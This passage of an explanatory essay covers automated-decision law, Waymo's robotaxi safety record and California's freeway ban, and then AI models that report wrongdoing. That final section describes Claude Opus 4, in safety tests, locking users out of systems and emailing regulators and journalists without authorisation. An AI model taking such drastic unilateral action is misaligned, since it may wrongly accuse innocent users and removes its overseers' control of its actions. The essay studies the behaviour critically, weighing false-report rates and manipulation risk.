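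The rule makes exceptions when an organisation needs such a decision for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Consent is of little use to a planner whose decisions affect a million people, so a government would probably need a law to authorise such a planner.

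Officials can also dispute whether a decision was solely automated. Ofqual maintained that its exam grades were not, because teachers and exam boards had taken part. The EU's Court of Justice made this defence harder in 2023, when it held in a case about a German credit-rating company that a computer-generated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A decision may therefore still count as solely automated even if a clerk approves it, when the clerk approves whatever the computer recommends.

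The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The Act does not require a person to make every decision. Legislation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as marking students' work, hiring staff and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a maker may not sell a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee, even if it has an excellent record.

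A narrower California prohibition, passed in 2026, bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire a worker. Even an employer that could show its software was right about every dismissal would need a person to take part in the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on workplace algorithms in 2025, objecting that its notification rules were too broad.

Legislatures can also relax such rules. The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions to be made without human involvement, as long as people can challenge them. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

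These rules mostly protect people from decisions made about them as individuals. Even in Europe, Article 22 probably would not have covered Boston's timetable, because it set hours for whole schools and an elected or appointed body could vote on it. Article 22 might not cover the city's hospital closure either, since the planner would be withdrawing a service from a district rather than refusing treatment to a named patient. The law is therefore much clearer about a single dismissal or benefit claim than about a decision that affects 60,000 people at once.

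Human review also takes time, which a system counting only outcomes would try to save. If an official spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 benefit claims, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. At ten seconds each, they would take 28 hours, but the official would have time to do little more than press a button.

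## Autonomous systems that act in public: robotaxis and AI models that report wrongdoing

A school timetable has no effect until officials adopt it, whereas robotaxis, which are driverless, make their own decisions on public streets, among people who never agreed to share the road with them. Their makers defend them much as a city would defend its hospital planner. They say that fewer people get hurt overall, although some of those who do get hurt would have been safe without robotaxis.

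Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars are a commercial product without an altruistic objective. Engineers design them to avoid every crash, whereas the cars in the 2016 study would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Waymo's cars are still a useful test of public acceptance, because they offer a large statistical benefit but also cause particular harms, and regulators can restrict or withdraw their permits.

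### How much safer the cars are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
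| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, this comes to about 182 crashes with injuries, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. Police never hear about many injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven much less.

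An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort that people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The IIHS comparison also left out freeways. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they used mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

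Neither comparison settles whether the cars prevent deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, says there isn't enough data on fatalities yet. Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles at the time, and he thinks they need a billion.

Rough arithmetic supports him. About 36,600 people die on American roads in a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, or one death for every 87 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June. Even if the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would be nearly a one in five chance of no more than one death. Over a billion miles, the expected number would be 11 or 12, and it would be hard to attribute a total of two or three to luck.

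Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, none considered the cars' fault. Human drivers ran into the back of two empty Waymos, and another driver reportedly hit a pedestrian and threw him against a third. Waymo's figures count injuries regardless of fault. Counted the same way, the fatal collisions are about as many as the national rate would predict, but the total is zero if only the cars' own errors count. Waymo says its cars have driven too little to draw a firm conclusion about deaths.

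Waymo's own mistakes also tend to be unlike those of human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the company's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, someone else ran into a Waymo, usually from behind. Where Waymo's cars did contribute, they had mostly been too cautious, for instance by stopping in a dangerous place. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, when almost any human driver would have moved. One such case hardly affects crash statistics, but it can reasonably disturb people who would have forgiven a more familiar mistake.

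Some critics accept the safety figures but object to using human drivers as the comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the safety of human drivers far too low a bar, and The New Republic points to roundabouts, street lighting and enforcement of speed limits as cheaper, proven ways to prevent crashes. Someone who favors those measures may agree that robotaxis are safer than people but deny that making roads safer requires accepting the harm robotaxis do. Waymo answers that cities can adopt those measures and allow robotaxis too, since private investors are paying for its cars.

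### A predicted death and a real cat

In October 2025 a journalist asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death "potentially caused by a robot" if robotaxis reduced traffic deaths overall. She replied, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the public should hold companies to a high standard of safety, and that Waymo plans for "when" such a crash happens rather than "whether".

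Her prediction is still untested, because none of the three fatal collisions was considered Waymo's fault. Two earlier cases went badly for other companies, but neither tests the prediction clearly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company sold its self-driving division two years later, according to NBC Bay Area. The car had a safety driver, so people could blame a human as well as the software. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed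 the company in December 2024. Cruise might have stayed in business if it had been honest about the injury, so its failure is as much evidence about trust in the owner as about tolerance of the harm.

The month Mawakana made her prediction, a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat well known in his San Francisco neighbourhood. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes an outcry and calls for stricter regulation. Human drivers run over cats too, but those deaths rarely become a political issue. KitKat's neighbours knew him and missed him, whereas the people whom Waymo's cars have spared from injury don't know they were spared, and neither would the stroke patients whom the hospital planner would save.

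Some of the anger was also about who had decided to allow the cars. State agencies issue the permits in California, so San Francisco could not have banned driverless cars even if most residents had wanted to. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, responded to KitKat's death by calling on the state to let voters in each county decide. The cars' continued presence in San Francisco is therefore weak evidence that San Franciscans accepted them, and better evidence that California did.

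In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Understanding AI, Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human could have. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds that the company said the car performed exactly as planned. Federal regulators opened an investigation anyway. A human driver might well have hit the child harder. But a careful one might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, so Waymo could have set too high a speed for that street even if it is right about the braking.

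Opponents elsewhere have often been more concerned about jobs than injuries. In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 that every driverless car should carry a human safety operator, and the Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, campaigned against robotaxis without one. The rule would remove most of the commercial reason for running driverless taxis. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani let Waymo's testing permit expire, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside the city. Hochul had defended the congestion toll, but the toll cost the people who paid it only a few dollars a trip. Taxi drivers could lose their livelihoods to robotaxis, and a lower crash rate would not compensate them for that loss.

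Meanwhile, ridership kept growing. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported a total of 127 million miles through September 2025, and that total more than doubled in the next nine months. Mileage is only a rough guide to demand, because the cars also drive empty between passengers and the company kept entering new cities.

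This growth is strong evidence that many riders accept the risk to themselves. It is weak evidence about whether cyclists, road workers and cat owners accept it, since they did not choose the risk and get no ride in return. A rider can also be happy with her own trip and still sign a petition after a crash in her street.

### California closes the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused the service after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct their software. It returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

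Despite the corrections, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

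A regulator who counted only injury crashes might have left Waymo's cars on the freeway. Nobody had been hurt, and the cars had an excellent record on city streets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars drove 5 million freeway miles a month, that human drivers would have one injury crash per million miles on the same trips, and that Waymo's cars would have half as many. Banning the cars from freeways would cause 2.5 more injury crashes a month. If they entered closed lanes eight times a month, about one in three of those incursions would have to injure somebody for the ban to prevent more injury crashes than it caused.

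The DMV gave a different reason. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes it as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The agency stressed that this had happened again despite an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. It will lift the ban when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so a lower overall crash rate would not be enough.

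Drivers have the same kind of duty. A motorist who has not had an accident in thirty years must still stay out of a closed lane where people are working, and her record does not excuse her from this. The duty protects particular people, so a benefit to someone on another road does not fulfill it. The European rules on automated decisions work similarly.

The DMV may instead have been weighing harms, and have taken the incursions as a warning about future deaths. Both large safety comparisons excluded freeways, so the agency lacked good evidence of a benefit there to weigh against the danger. A car that repeatedly drives past cones at freeway speed may also kill a worker before there is enough data to show that it is dangerous. The agency's public statements fit either explanation.

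Both fit the facts better than a general rejection of robotaxis does. The ban covered the roads where the failures had happened, and Waymo could still operate on surface streets, where most of the favourable evidence comes from. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Regulators had handled earlier failures similarly. In December 2025, after cars had passed school buses whose warning lights were flashing, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles but kept operating. The California Teamsters, however, have demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence altogether, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

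Later reports strengthened the case for the restriction. In late November, Waymo recalled about 4,500 robotaxis. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could drive in order to avoid closures. The freeway suspension was still in force at the time of the recall.

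The California case suggests that good results would not excuse the hospital planner from specific obligations. The law might require six months' notice before a hospital closes, and the planner might give only two because each month of delay would lead to more deaths. The council could then suspend the planner without disputing its figures or deciding that the closure was wrong.

### The model that wrote to the regulator

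Waymo's cars cause harm by failing at their task, whereas an AI model in 2025 tests abandoned its assigned role because it had found apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic described the behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on its safety tests published with the models in May 2025.

Testers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional organisation whose staff were doing something seriously wrong. They gave it tools, such as a command line and email, that let it act outside the conversation. They also gave it instructions that encouraged initiative, for example to act boldly in service of its values. Under this combination of conditions, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of computer systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police.

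In one example, the model worked for a healthcare company and found plans to falsify the safety results of a drug trial. Without being asked, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration, listed its evidence and urged the agency to act. The company, drug and fraud were invented, and no real person was accused.

Anthropic said that earlier models had done similar things, though somewhat less readily than Claude Opus 4. It thought that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could easily go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information, and it advised customers to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. Other companies' models can also report wrongdoing. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, found that how often they did so varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions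 encouraged moral behaviour, and less often when they had a more complex task or more obvious alternatives to reporting.

The public reaction began when Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, posted a short summary on X, writing that the model would contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral. Developers and AI users objected at once. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. Others pointed out that language models often mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour did not occur in normal use.

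This reaction is poor evidence about society as a whole. It came mostly from people who build or use AI products and chose to comment online. Many of them had probably read the post but not the description of the tests. They were also imagining themselves as the person the model reports, and nobody asked patients whether they would want an AI to report a falsified drug trial.

### Why a correct report might still be unwelcome

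The drug trial presents a clear case for reporting. If the model only refuses to alter the data, a manager can alter it herself, and patients may die from a medicine that regulators would have rejected. Many people would admire an employee who reported the fraud, and some laws protect employees who do. Unlike the residents of the hospital district, who have done nothing wrong, the manager loses little that she was entitled to keep, since an employer has no right to secrecy about a crime that endangers the public.

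The most practical objection is that serious fraud is rare, so most of the people reported by even an accurate model could be innocent. Suppose a model handles 10 million business tasks, each for a different user, and one in 10,000 involves serious fraud. The model reports 90 per cent of the frauds and only one honest user in a thousand. That produces 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 92 per cent of its reports are false. For half its reports to be right, it could report no more than about one honest user in 11,000. These rates are invented, but the problem exists wherever honest users greatly outnumber dishonest ones.

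A human employee who suspects wrongdoing can make a mistake less likely by waiting a week, asking a colleague or checking whether a strange spreadsheet was a training exercise. An AI model often sees only the documents in front of it. Someone could also trick it, for example by planting false evidence to make it accuse a rival. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake, so one misunderstanding about accounting could lead to accusations against hundreds of companies.

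Better accuracy would answer these objections, but not the complaint about betrayal. Someone who gives an AI access to her email expects it to work for her. Even if she is guilty, she may deny that a software product has any standing to report her. If users come to see the model as an informant, they may hide things from it, including honest mistakes it could have helped them correct. But a tool that serves its owner whatever she does would also help her defraud other people, most of whom are not its customers.

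Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It says that reporting severe human misconduct to an appropriate outside party without authorisation could in principle be compatible with safety, once a model has exhausted its other options. For now, however, it tells Claude to basically rule this out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great damage, and society has not adapted to unauthorised reporting by AI or set up support for it.

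The constitution says that this may sometimes mean doing less than an exemplary human professional would. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, suggest another course or refuse to continue. If someone with the authority to do so has given it a channel for reporting a certain kind of problem, it may use that channel.

Under the third reason, society's lack of readiness is part of the case for restraint even when the model is right about the wrongdoing. Anthropic cites no survey showing that society is unready, and it has a commercial interest in customers trusting its product, much as Russell predicted for makers of household robots. But part of the claim about support is easy to check. A human whistleblower can explain herself under questioning, may have legal protection and can face penalties for a malicious lie. There is no comparable system for an AI model, and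 an agency that received 10,000 mistaken reports would have trouble finding the 900 that mattered.

A designated reporting channel would remove some of these difficulties. The city could appoint an inspector to receive the hospital planner's reports of falsified death figures, publish the rules for such reports, and let anyone accused reply before the inspector acts. Hospital managers might still dislike the arrangement, but they would know about it before they gave the planner their data. The inspector could also withdraw the planner's access to the channel if too many of its accusations proved false.
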